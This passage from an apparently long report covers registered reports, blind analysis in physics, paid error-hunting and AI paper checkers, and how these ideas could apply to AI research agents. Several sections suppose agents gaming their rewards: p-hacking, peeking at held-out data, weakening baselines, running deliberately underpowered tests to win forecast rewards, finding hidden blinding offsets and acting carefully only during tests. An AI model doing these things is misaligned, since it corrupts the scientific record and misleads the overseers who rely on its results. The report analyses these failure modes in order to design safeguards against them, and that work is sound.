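2. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the methods can answer it. They can ask for changes while it is still possible to make them.
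3. If satisfied, the journal gives "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors carry out the agreed study properly.
4. The authors do the study and add the results and their interpretation.
5. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and drew reasonable conclusions. They cannot reject the paper because the result is null.

Researchers who only preregister a study still have little hope of publishing a null result. If a journal has accepted the study before seeing its results, they have no need to p-hack and no reason to abandon the paper.

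Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports with the first hypothesis in 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results were positive in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Publication bias of the size found in TESS could explain only part of this gap. If 44% of all studies had positive results, and a positive result was three times as likely to be published as a null one, about 70% of published results would be positive. For that share to reach 96%, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely to be published as null ones. The rest must come from stronger publication bias in psychology, from p-hacking and HARKing, or from differences between the studies.

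An older comparison comes from parapsychology, where most scientists are confident that the effects being studied do not exist. From 1976, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* invited researchers to submit their designs for review before collecting data. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, counted the results of the journal's experiments on psychic abilities over the next 17 years. If such abilities do not exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. In the papers accepted in advance, 11 of 131 tests were significant (8.4%), which is compatible with chance, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the ordinary papers. The excess in the ordinary papers is hard to explain without selective reporting or flawed experiments.

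Registered reports also seem to be better studies. The Center for Open Science describes an experiment in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. The raters judged the methods before they read the results. Registered reports scored higher on average on every criterion. The advantage was substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis but slight for the novelty of the question, so there was little sign that the format makes research less original.

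A journal can also hide existing results from reviewers. In 2016, the political scientist Michael Findley and colleagues reported on a special issue of *Comparative Political Studies* that required authors to submit papers with no mention of their results. The journal received 19 submissions and accepted three. Findley and colleagues thought that reviewers paid much more attention to theory and design than usual, but that it was hard to decide in advance what a null result would mean. The pilot had no comparison group, so it shows only that a journal can review papers this way.

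### Rival explanations

The table gives the share of positive results in each comparison.

| Comparison | Ordinary studies | Studies with a prior commitment | What else may have differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart trials, registration (Kaplan and Irvin) | 57% | 8% | Medical care and the funder's role |
| Psychology, preregistration (van den Akker and colleagues) | 68% | 69% | Sample size and the way of counting |
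| Psychology, registered reports (Scheel and colleagues) | 96% | 44% | More replications among the registered reports |
| Parapsychology, early registered reports (Wiseman and colleagues) | 28% | 8% | Quality of the experiments |

None of these comparisons assigned studies to the two groups at random. Researchers who volunteer for a registered report may be more careful than others, or may expect a null result and want a guarantee of publication. Half of the comparison papers in the ratings experiment had the same lead authors as the registered reports, which partly controls for differences between researchers, but those authors may have saved their best designs for the stricter format.

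The format also attracts different kinds of research. In the journal *Cortex*, Binney and colleagues found that nearly half of the ordinary articles studied patients with neurological or similar conditions, compared with only one of 62 registered reports. In psychology, many registered reports replicate doubtful findings, so they would be expected to fail more often. But an earlier count, Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology*, found positive results in 36% of the registered reports that were replications and 54% of those that were original studies. Even 54% is far below the 96% for ordinary articles, so replications account for only a small part of the gap.

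Overall, the case for registered reports is considerably stronger than the case for preregistration alone. Pick, Takola and colleagues reach the same view in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* after reviewing evidence from several fields. They point out that some of the studies usually cited in favour of preregistration mixed the two formats.

Two randomised trials could help settle the matter. The Center for Open Science's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes one that opened in 2023, for researchers who want early access to data from a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. A lottery assigns each volunteer either to preregister or to submit a registered report. The trial compares the two reforms with each other, so it can't show how much either improves on ordinary publishing.

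In the other trial, which takes place at journals, authors whose reviewers ask for new data or analyses are randomly assigned either to revise as usual or to submit a plan for the extra work first. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* reports that a pilot at seven journals had randomised 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025, only five of which had reached a final decision.

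### Paying an agent whatever it finds

The equivalent for a research agent would be a reward that does not depend on its result. Even without a career or a conscience, an agent that received the same reward for a null result as for a discovery would gain nothing by p-hacking, peeking at held-out data or weakening a baseline.

But the agent would also gain nothing by doing the experiment well. If it earns one point for any finished study, its best strategy is to finish as quickly as possible, with a tiny sample and unchecked code. Careless experiments often miss real effects, so the literature could fill up with uninformative null results. Scientists who write registered reports are in a similar position after acceptance, but they still have reasons to do the work well, because they want to know the answer and colleagues will read the paper. Training may not give an agent either reason.

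A developer could instead reward the agent for a good plan, as the first round of review does. The agent would then learn to write plans that please the reviewer, and the reviewer's approval would become another target for specification gaming. The second round of review would have to check every step of the work, and many faults in agents' papers are hard to find even with the logs.

### Scoring an agent's forecast

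A better design would pay the agent for knowing what will happen. The agent studies a question in whatever way it likes and then states the probability that an independent experiment will find an effect. Somebody else runs that experiment, and the agent earns

1 − (outcome − forecast)²

where the outcome is 1 if the experiment finds the effect and 0 if it does not. Statisticians call the squared part of this formula the Brier score. A confident forecast of failure followed by a failure earns as much as a confident forecast of success followed by a success, so the agent has no reason to prefer positive results.

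The formula also makes it best for the agent to forecast honestly. Suppose the agent has good reason to think that a new training method has a 70% chance of beating the baseline. The table shows what it would earn by stating different forecasts.

| Stated forecast | Reward if the method wins | Reward if it loses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
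| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Unlike a flat reward, this one gives the agent a reason to work carefully. If the agent starts with no idea whether the method works and does no research, its best forecast is 50%, which earns 0.75. A sloppy study that points to the right answer 60% of the time raises its average reward to 0.76, while a careful study that is right 90% of the time raises it to 0.91. P-hacking its own study would only mislead the agent about what to forecast.

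None of this works if the agent measures the outcome itself. It could forecast with certainty that the method has no effect, then run an experiment too small to detect an effect. At the usual significance threshold, that experiment would come out null about 95% of the time, for an average reward of 0.95. The agent would get more reward by sabotaging the test than by doing careful, honest research. It could also forecast with certainty that the method works, then p-hack the test.

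Someone with no stake in the forecast must therefore measure the outcome, using data that the agent can't reach. A second copy of the same agent would not be independent enough. Independent measurement is expensive, but it does not have to cover every study. A developer could test one forecast in ten, chosen at random after the agent has committed to its forecasts, and multiply the reward for that one by ten. The average reward stays the same, although individual rewards vary more. Testing a tenth of the forecasts could still be slow and expensive in fields that need animals or patients.

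An agent that picked its own questions would also choose easy ones, since a forecast of 99% on something obvious earns about 0.99. To prevent this, the developer could collect a reference forecast from experts or another model and pay only for improvement on it:

(outcome − reference forecast)² − (outcome − agent's forecast)²

The agent then gains almost nothing from an obvious question, because the reference forecast is already right. If the experts give a popular idea an 80% chance and the agent correctly gives it 20%, the agent gains 0.36 on average. It would gain the same for correctly giving an unpopular idea 80% when the experts had said 20%. The score still doesn't measure whether a question is worth asking, so people would have to judge that, as reviewers do in the first round of a registered report.

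Developers have already tried parts of this design. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT trained language models with a reward that combined credit for correct answers with a Brier score for the models' stated confidence. The models' confidence became much more accurate, and they answered as many questions correctly as before. Rosu and Wang gave their AI auditors credit for correct null results. In both cases the trainers already knew the right answers. Nobody knows the answer to a new scientific question, so training on one would have to wait for the independent experiment.

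### What agents learn from a literature short of null results

Changing an agent's reward does not remove publication bias from the papers it reads. Suppose 40 teams have tried a technique, and it worked for 20 of them. At the publication rates in TESS, 12 of the successes and 4 of the failures would be published. An agent that searched the literature would find that the technique worked in 75% of published attempts, although it worked in only 50% of all attempts. If the agent knew the publication rates, it could correct the success rate, but it still couldn't find out what the 16 teams with unpublished failures had tried, so it might repeat their work.

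In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the difference between how often the literature presents claims as successful and how often they are true. For psychology, Chauhan subtracts a replication rate of 36% from a positive-result rate of about 92% to get a gap of 56 percentage points. This estimate is probably too high, because some claims that failed to replicate are true.

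Chauhan argues that an agent can widen the gap at three points. A search phrased as a hypothesis tends to find papers that support the hypothesis. A language model then turns mixed evidence into an overly consistent account, and an automated reviewer favors confident claims. As an illustration, Chauhan multiplies the gap by 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a total factor of 2.18.

These multipliers are assumptions that Chauhan chose as cautious values in light of related research, and nobody measured them in a working agent. The result, 0.56 × 2.18 = 1.22, also cannot be a gap in the original sense, because a difference between two proportions cannot exceed 1. Chauhan calls it an index, not a probability, but uses the same symbol for both 2.18 and 1.22. The argument is a good reason to expect some amplification, but it does not show how much.

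One of Chauhan's examples is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. Many published experiments supported it, but a large preregistered replication in 2016 found little sign of the effect. An agent that retrieved only the earlier papers would find consistent evidence for the theory and might propose new treatments based on it. An expert would notice one such proposal but could not keep up with thousands. The problem could also compound, because later agents will read the papers that today's agents write.

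Chauhan proposes databases of null results that agents can search, along with tests of whether agents notice retractions. Agents could fill such databases quickly, since writing up a failed experiment takes them little effort. But a null result from broken code would mislead later agents just as a false discovery would. Each entry should therefore include evidence that the experiment could have worked, such as a run where the same code detected an effect deliberately planted in the data.

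## Blind analysis in physics and its automated equivalents

A journal that accepts a registered report promises to publish it whatever its results. Many physicists go further and use blind analysis, in which they hide the true result from themselves until they have fixed every step of the analysis.

### Why physicists hide results from themselves

Between 1930 and 1940, physicists published four measurements of the speed of light that were about 17 kilometres per second too low. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) quotes a later investigator who suspected that people searched for errors until their results were close to the accepted value, and then stopped.

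Klein and Roodman also looked at older measurements of four quantities, including the neutron's lifetime. The average squared gap between a new measurement and the published average at the time was 1.6 times what the stated errors would predict. The average squared gap from the modern value was 3 times the prediction, so the measurements were closer to what physicists already believed than to the truth. They regard this as only circumstantial evidence of bias, because they picked the four quantities themselves and several experiments may have shared a technique with the same unknown flaw.

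Stopping early can spoil a result even if every correction is right. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 100 and the accepted value is 96. A physicist's analysis contains six bugs, three that each raise the result by 2 and three that each lower it by 2, so she happens to get 100. This looks too high to her, so she searches for bugs that raise the result. She finds two, fixes them, gets 96 and stops. Both fixes were correct, but they moved the result away from the true value. As *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* explains, the experimenter should stop when she believes she has dealt with all the substantial biases, not when her result agrees with the accepted value.

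Bias can also create false discoveries. Physicists looking for a new particle use a series of selection rules, called cuts, to discard most events, then check whether more remain than expected. In Klein and Roodman's example, an experiment starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten cuts, each of which should keep 90%. About 872 events should remain, give or take 30. If the physicist adjusts each cut while watching the result, and so keeps 1% too many events each time, about 963 remain, an excess of three standard deviations even though there is no new particle.

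Researchers can make either mistake without being ambitious, and so can AI agents. Coding agents learn to revise a program until it passes its tests, and an agent that knows the accepted value of a constant could similarly revise its analysis until the result agrees with that value.

### Ways of hiding a result

The simplest method is a hidden offset, a secret number that software adds to or subtracts from the result. Suppose a physicist is measuring how long neutrons survive outside an atom, and the accepted value is 885 seconds. Her data give 880.4, but the software subtracts 23.7 and shows her 856.7. She then corrects a fault in a detector, and the figure rises to 858.2. She can see that the correction added 1.5 seconds, but not that it moved the result towards the accepted value. When she has finished, the software removes the offset and shows 881.9.

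KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, was the first to use this method. Its software drew the offset from a bell curve with a standard deviation at least 30 times as large as the error the team was aiming for. It also reversed the sign of the result at random, so nobody could tell whether a correction had raised or lowered it. The team had to drop this second step early to assess its errors. The physicists removed the offset only a week before they announced the result.

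An offset can't hide a count of rare events, so physicists often hide the signal region instead, meaning the range of measurements where the events would appear. Around 1990, a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory used this method to look for a kaon decay that the known laws of physics forbid. The team hid the events in the signal region and tuned its selection criteria on events outside it. When the team opened the region, it found no events there. The method works only if researchers know where the signal should be.

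Scrambling labels works well for comparisons between groups. The BABAR experiment compared the decays of certain particles with those of their antimatter counterparts. Its physicists had to inspect plots that would have revealed the difference, so they flipped one of the two distributions and shifted both by a secret amount. A medical researcher could similarly have some patients' treatment labels secretly swapped while she cleans the data.

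### The secret clock in the muon g-2 experiment

The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, behaves like a tiny magnet that wobbles in a magnetic field. Undiscovered particles could slightly change the rate of the wobble. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory had come out 3.7 standard deviations above the theoretical prediction. Physicists at Fermilab, another US laboratory, then built the muon g-2 experiment to confirm or refute this, so everyone involved knew that confirming it would be the exciting result.

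*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (Abi, Albahri and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team hid the answer. The detectors timed the muons with a clock that nominally ticked 40 million times a second. People outside the collaboration set the clock to a slightly different rate and kept that rate secret. If it ran 10 parts per million slow, for example, the muons would seem to wobble 10 parts per million too fast. The change could be as large as 25 parts per million in either direction, while measurement and theory disagreed by only about 2.

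Several groups analysed the data separately, and each also had its own secret offset in its software, so they could not compare answers. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the groups switched to a common offset shortly before the end of the final round, which let them compare their analyses without learning the true result. The comparison exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses that went into the average, and fixing them changed those results by a few parts per billion. The team learned the clock's real rate only after it had frozen everything.

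The first result, in 2021, was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction, or 4.2 when combined with earlier measurements. The final result, in June 2025, agreed with it and was accurate to 127 parts per billion, better than the goal of 140, according to Mainz University's *Muon g-2 collaboration announces most precise measurement of the anomalous magnetic moment* (2025). By then, theorists had calculated a new prediction using a different method. The measurement is consistent with this prediction (Charity, *Highlights from muon g − 2*, 2025), so the apparent sign of new physics has disappeared.

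The agreement between rounds is more convincing because the analysts could not steer later results towards the first one. Blinding did not prevent ordinary errors, and in the final round Aguillard and colleagues corrected a small problem in software from an earlier round.

### LIGO's planted signal

On 16 September 2010, the two American LIGO detectors and their European partner, Virgo, picked up what looked like a gravitational wave from two very dense objects spiralling together. Nobody had directly detected a gravitational wave before. The scientists knew that a small team had permission to fake a signal by moving the detectors' mirrors, but they did not know whether it had done so.

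Scientists from the LIGO and Virgo collaborations spent about six months checking the signal. They estimated that noise would produce a signal like it only once in about 7,000 years, and they wrote a paper announcing the discovery. In March 2011, they opened a sealed envelope at a meeting in California and learned that the signal had been deliberately added to the data.

The exercise tested whether hundreds of people could recognise a real signal and agree on what to say about it. They passed, but their success with one strong signal is little evidence of how they would handle weak ones. The test was also expensive, and it left some suspicion, so when LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in 2015, the scientists had to make sure that nobody had planted it.

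Developers could test research agents in a similar way, by planting effects in some datasets and counting how many the agent misses. The agent must not be able to tell these datasets from ordinary work, or it might be careful only during tests.

### The case for wider use, and the costs

In 2015, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in *Nature* that biologists, psychologists and social scientists should also analyse data blind. Perlmutter's group had been doing so with measurements of exploding stars since 2003. They thought preregistration was not enough, because researchers can't foresee every decision or programming bug. A blind analyst can respond to surprises in the data without seeing how each response changes the answer.

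The most serious drawback of blinding is that researchers may miss something unexpected. One physicist told Klein and Roodman that his team was so focused on removing background events that it overlooked a real signal it could have seen on the first day. Blinding also can't be used where people must inspect each event to decide whether it counts, and it doesn't correct for faulty instruments. It guards against unconscious bias but doesn't stop someone determined to cheat from looking at what is hidden.

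Physicists disagree about what to do if they find a mistake after unblinding. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) holds that an analysis is fully blind only if the team accepts the result without changing any step. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, and suggest that the paper describe any changes made after unblinding. Their rule seems better, provided researchers follow it. Chekanov (2021), in *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics*, argues that physicists use blinding inconsistently and often fail to explain how strict it was.

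### Locking an agent's plan

A hidden offset on the agent's own computer would be weak protection, because the agent could find the file that contains it. A stronger system would keep the data somewhere else. It could work like this:

1. The agent develops its analysis on practice data, such as a simulation or the real dataset with its labels shuffled.
2. It submits a plan that contains the hypothesis, the exact code and the result that would count as support.
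3. A registry publishes the time and a hash of the plan, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
4. A separate service, the only program that can read the real data, runs the code once.
5. The service sends the result to the agent and to a public log at the same moment, so nobody can bury a failure.
6. If the agent wants another analysis, it submits a new plan, and the log shows that it had already seen the first result.

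Unlike human preregistration, this system doesn't rely on researchers being honest or on secret studies being expensive to run, but it does rely on whoever runs the service, as the muon experiment relied on the people who set the clock. Each extra run also makes the data less reliable as a test, as with any reused holdout.

### Proposals and early tests

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a machine-readable database before running any simulation or laboratory test. An agent's software could do this with one automatic request. The database would also preserve failures that journals don't publish. The request alone would not stop an agent from running the test first and registering the hypothesis afterwards.

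Their experiment on how similar AI-generated ideas are gives another reason to want such a database. When they asked for ten new hypotheses based on a materials-science paper, one model produced the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten different models produced only 3.6. If thousands of agents test the same few ideas, readers will need to know how many agents tested each one.

In *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, Zhou and Yu (2026) describe a project in which their team used language models to study provincial guidelines for research funding. The team sealed its decision rule in advance, and a separate program applied the rule once to years of data that the team had never read. The result was "No-Go", so the team withdrew its main claim and stopped work, as the rule required. This is a single case reported by the team itself, with no comparison case.

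Zhou and Yu's records also show that a claim can pass a formal check without sufficient evidence. All 167 claims in their register had evidence attached, but an auditor who examined 30 of them found the evidence sufficient for only 10.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested a way to stop researchers from tuning their analysis to get a result, without needing a special service. Researchers often use language models to label data, and can reword the prompt until the labels give the answer they want. Under this protocol, they register the prompt, the settings and a list of eligible future models, then run the analysis on the first eligible model to be released. They can't tune the prompt on an unreleased model unless they work for its developer.

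Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. In one task, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were publicly available. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories. The later day had fewer about half the time. The researchers counted a model as steered if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time.

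| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which a combination steered a model | 23 | 44 |
| The same combination failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |

Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment. Of seven combinations that had steered the last model before registration, only one steered the first model released afterwards. Four of the six later models could still be steered by at least one of the 11 combinations, so waiting for a better model would not have been enough without also committing to one combination. The median wait for the next model was about ten days.

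Many of these effects were too small to be statistically significant. With 100 diaries, a result has to reach 59% to be significant, and only two in the diary task did. But the full results also show that a cheat gains little by tuning on an old model. In the diary task, a combination that had steered one model steered the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% across all models and combinations. In the review task, the figures were 26% and 12%, so some of the advantage carried over to the next model. The protocol also changes only the model, so it would not remove an effect caused by a fluke in the dataset.

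*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) is about agents as the subjects of behavioural experiments, not as researchers. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, depending on the model, prompt and other choices.

Some economists doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that researchers are most tempted to search for a version that works when experiments are this cheap and quick. Preregistration does little if researchers can search before registering, so Vaccaro's template asks how many prompts and models they have already tried. People may not answer honestly, but a research agent's run log could supply the number.

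None of these projects compared agents working under a full lock with agents free to read the data. In a simple test, developers could give the same agents datasets with no real effects, make half of the agents use the service, and compare the number of false discoveries.

### Limits of enforced plans

A lock enforces only what is in the plan. If an agent's plan is to test whether a treatment "improves health", and the dataset has six measures of health and four age groups, the agent has 24 chances to succeed. Requiring code instead of prose removes most of this vagueness, but code can still contain loopholes, such as an instruction to try a second outcome if the first one fails. The service could catch these by first running the code on shuffled copies of the data and rejecting any plan that reports a discovery in far more than 5% of them.

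An agent could also register many plans and show only one. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, as Thomas and colleagues note, but an agent can easily reword a plan. It is safer for the service that holds the data to count runs, since this catches attempts from different accounts.

Hiding the data fails if the model already learned the result in training, as Shin warned about economic data. Shuffling or renaming columns may not help if the agent recognises the dataset. The surest remedy is to use data collected after the model's training ended, though researchers may have to wait a long time for it.

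Exploratory work is harder still, because nobody can write a detailed plan for a search without knowing its target. Physicists often explore a small part of the data and lock the rest. In one search, LIGO's scientists explored 10% of their data and left it out of the final result. If a study has 80% power with its full sample, giving up a tenth of the data lowers the power to 76%, and giving up half lowers it to 51%. An agent that simulates its own data can explore freely and then generate a fresh set for the test, but an economist with a few dozen quarters of growth figures can't generate more.

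## Trials of paid error-hunting, red teams and adversarial collaboration

An analysis plan that nobody can change may still contain a bug. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on national debt that encouraged European governments to cut spending. Because of a spreadsheet error, a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries they meant to include. A doctoral student found the error three years later while trying to reproduce the results for a class assignment. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but stood by their overall conclusion.

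Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, argues that science can't rely on such accidents. In February 2024, he and his colleagues launched ERROR, which pays people to look for mistakes in published papers, much as software companies pay hackers who report security flaws.

### Paying for errors in published papers

ERROR selects psychology papers published since 2015 that are still cited regularly, according to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. It pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check a paper's code, statistics and citations. Bonuses rise with the severity of the errors, up to 2,500 francs for those that lead to a major correction or a retraction. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, an ERROR supervisor evaluates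 the reviewer's report and lets the authors respond before the programme recommends anything from a small correction to a retraction.

The first review, published in May 2024, found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that his dataset contained at least one error the review had missed.

The programme planned to review 100 papers in four years on a budget of 250,000 francs, but by August 2024 only 17 of the 134 authors it had approached had agreed to take part. Some had lost their data or could not legally share them, and most did not reply. *ERЯOR*, by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, describes the programme's two main goals as estimating how common errors are and finding out whether paying for error detection is worth the cost. Authors who doubt their own work have good reason not to reply, which undermines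 the first goal. A journal that required data and code with every agent's paper would not have this problem.

A newer project, Audit Clinical Evidence, found 139 violations of research integrity in its first two audits of published clinical trials (Jané and Mvududu, 2026, *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*). One trial can contain many violations, so the count is weak evidence of how common bad trials are. But 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had already cited the flawed trials, which is a good argument for finding errors before publication.

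### Red teams

A red team is a group hired to attack a piece of work so that its owners can fix the weaknesses. In *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) describe a trial on one psychology manuscript that was ready for submission. They and their colleagues picked five critics by lottery from 22 volunteers, one for each of five kinds of expertise. Each critic received $200, three weeks, and full access to the materials, data and code. The organisers also gave charity $100 for each issue the critics found that might invalidate a conclusion, and $10 or $20 for each minor issue.

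The critics filed 107 reports. A neutral arbiter accepted 18 separate issues as critical, five of them major, including two previously unknown limitations of the study's main experimental manipulation. The fees and donations came to $1,660, or $332 for each major issue. The authors postponed submission and began a new study to deal with some of the problems.

The trial was cheap, but $200 is low pay for weeks of skilled work, and critics might want more if such work became routine. The critics said the donations had not motivated them much. The arbiter also had to read about six reports for every issue he accepted. Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that a red team is feasible. They tried it on a single manuscript, whose authors had volunteered. They did not test how many of the same errors ordinary reviewers would have found, though reviewers who see only the paper usually miss most planted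 errors.

The critics arrived after the data had been collected, too late to fix the experiment. An AI critic could look for design flaws in another agent's plan before the experiment starts, when they are easy to fix.

### Opponents who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, scientists who disagree design a test together and say in advance what each expects, instead of disputing what a study shows after it is finished. Psychologists usually trace the approach to a 2001 paper by Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman had shown that people often judge a woman described as politically active more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the mistake came largely from how the question was worded. The two agreed on experiments, with Mellers as arbiter, but still interpreted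 the results differently.

The largest test of this kind compared two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a network of brain cells influences itself, and its supporters place that network mainly in the back of the brain. Global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues set out the test in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years before the results appeared.

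In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), known as the Cogitate Consortium, showed 256 people faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while recording their brain activity. Supporters of both theories had agreed on the predictions and on the rules for passing or failing. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data, tuning their methods on a third of the participants and testing the predictions on the rest. The table gives the main results. Those in the second and third rows come mostly from patients with electrodes in their brains.

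| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what the person sees? | Best from the back of the brain. **Confirmed** | From the prefrontal cortex. **Partly confirmed:** it revealed the type of image but mostly not which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image. **Confirmed**, at 25 of 657 electrodes | Prefrontal activity flares when the image appears and again when it vanishes. **Not confirmed:** none of 655 electrodes showed this pattern |
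| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, throughout. **Not confirmed:** the link was brief | The prefrontal cortex and areas that recognise images, briefly. **Mixed:** absent on the registered measure, present on another |

The dispute began before the paper came out. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory, reviewed the project in 2023. The New York Times (2025) reports that he wrote that it did not meaningfully test the theories, partly because the team had not specified exactly where in the brain it would look. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

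According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to name a winner, and supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. Supporters of integrated information theory count two of their three predictions as confirmed. Ferrante and colleagues had foreseen this difficulty. The experiment tested each theory's claim about where in the brain consciousness is located, and a theorist can revise that claim and keep the theory. Still, everyone can now see which predictions failed, and neither side can say that its opponents chose the test. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

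Two AI agents could take opposite sides of a question and agree on a test within minutes. They have no reputations to defend, so they may concede more readily than people do. But an agent that has just been assigned to oppose a theory may not know its weakest points as well as a scientist who has argued against it for 20 years.

### AI critics and the people who check them

AI makes it affordable to check every paper for errors. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers, looking only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas and miscalculations. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers reviewed 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263, so 17% were false alarms. When they planted 90 errors in their own papers, the checker found 60% of them.

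Results for other checkers have been similar. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* reports that the Black Spatula Project, which also uses AI to find errors, has a false-alarm rate of about 10% and costs between 15 cents and a few dollars a paper. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a free checker offered to the public. Users liked 1.44 of its comments for every one they disliked, and complained mostly about false alarms and nitpicking.

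Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI checkers on economics papers. On papers with a single error, the share of errors that the best model found rose from about 30% to 99% in 18 months. Models do worse when a paper has several errors, and their stated confidence is too unreliable to show which flags a person can safely skip.

So people still have to check the flags. If a journal ran a checker like Bianchi's on 1,000 papers, it would get 4,660 flags, about 780 of them false. An expert who needed ten minutes per flag would take 777 hours to judge them all, or nearly five months of full-time work.

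The false-alarm rate also depends on how many errors the papers contain. If the checker misreads a correct formula about as often in a good paper as in a bad one, the 780 false flags will remain even when authors make fewer mistakes. The table shows the effect, assuming that the checker always finds 60% of real errors.

| Real errors per paper | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false | Expert's time | Time per real error found |
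|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 (roughly today's rate) | 3,880 | 780 | 17% | 777 hours | 12 minutes |
| 0.65 | 388 | 780 | 67% | 195 hours | 30 minutes |
| 0.065 | 39 | 780 | 95% | 137 hours | 3.5 hours |

A checker that is useful on careless papers could therefore waste most of an expert's time on careful ones. Agents that ran the same checker on their drafts and fixed the errors it found before submitting would push a journal towards the bottom row.

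The expert could save time by looking only at the flags the checker marked as serious, but would miss some potentially serious errors. In Bianchi's sample, the researchers judged 86 of the 263 confirmed errors potentially serious. The checker had marked 62 of those 86 as serious, so the expert would have missed the other 24.

### Agents that try to refute their own claims

Reading a paper for mistakes does not test whether its conclusion is true. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, propose that agents should mainly look for ways in which a claim could fail. Each claim would come with a record of the best attempt to refute it, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the claim. Scientists have long known that they should try to refute their claims, but they preferred to spend the time on their next paper. An agent that can produce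 an analysis for almost nothing can also attempt to refute it for almost nothing.

Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey to show the danger of one-sided analysis. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed and the other to find no link, and told both to use only defensible methods. Both succeeded. The first agent found that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second found no significant link (p = 0.855).

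These results conflict less than they seem to. For the same 10 nanomoles, the second agent's margin of error runs from a fall of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.06, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect. An agent told to refute a claim could use a similarly imprecise analysis against any weak but real finding, and an agent told to defend its own claim could choose attacks that were bound to fail.

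An attempted refutation should therefore count only if it had a good chance of giving the right answer. The critic could show this by running its test on two altered copies of the data, one with the effect added and one with it removed. The critic should also state in advance what result would refute the claim, as the Cogitate teams did.

Fa and Culjak don't think more analysis of old data can settle most scientific questions. They would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until somebody tests them with a new experiment. This rule is hard to follow in medicine, where experiments are slow, but much easier in machine learning. An agent that credits a gain to a new component can remove the component, retrain the model and see whether the gain disappears.

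### Shared blind spots, invented errors and disputes

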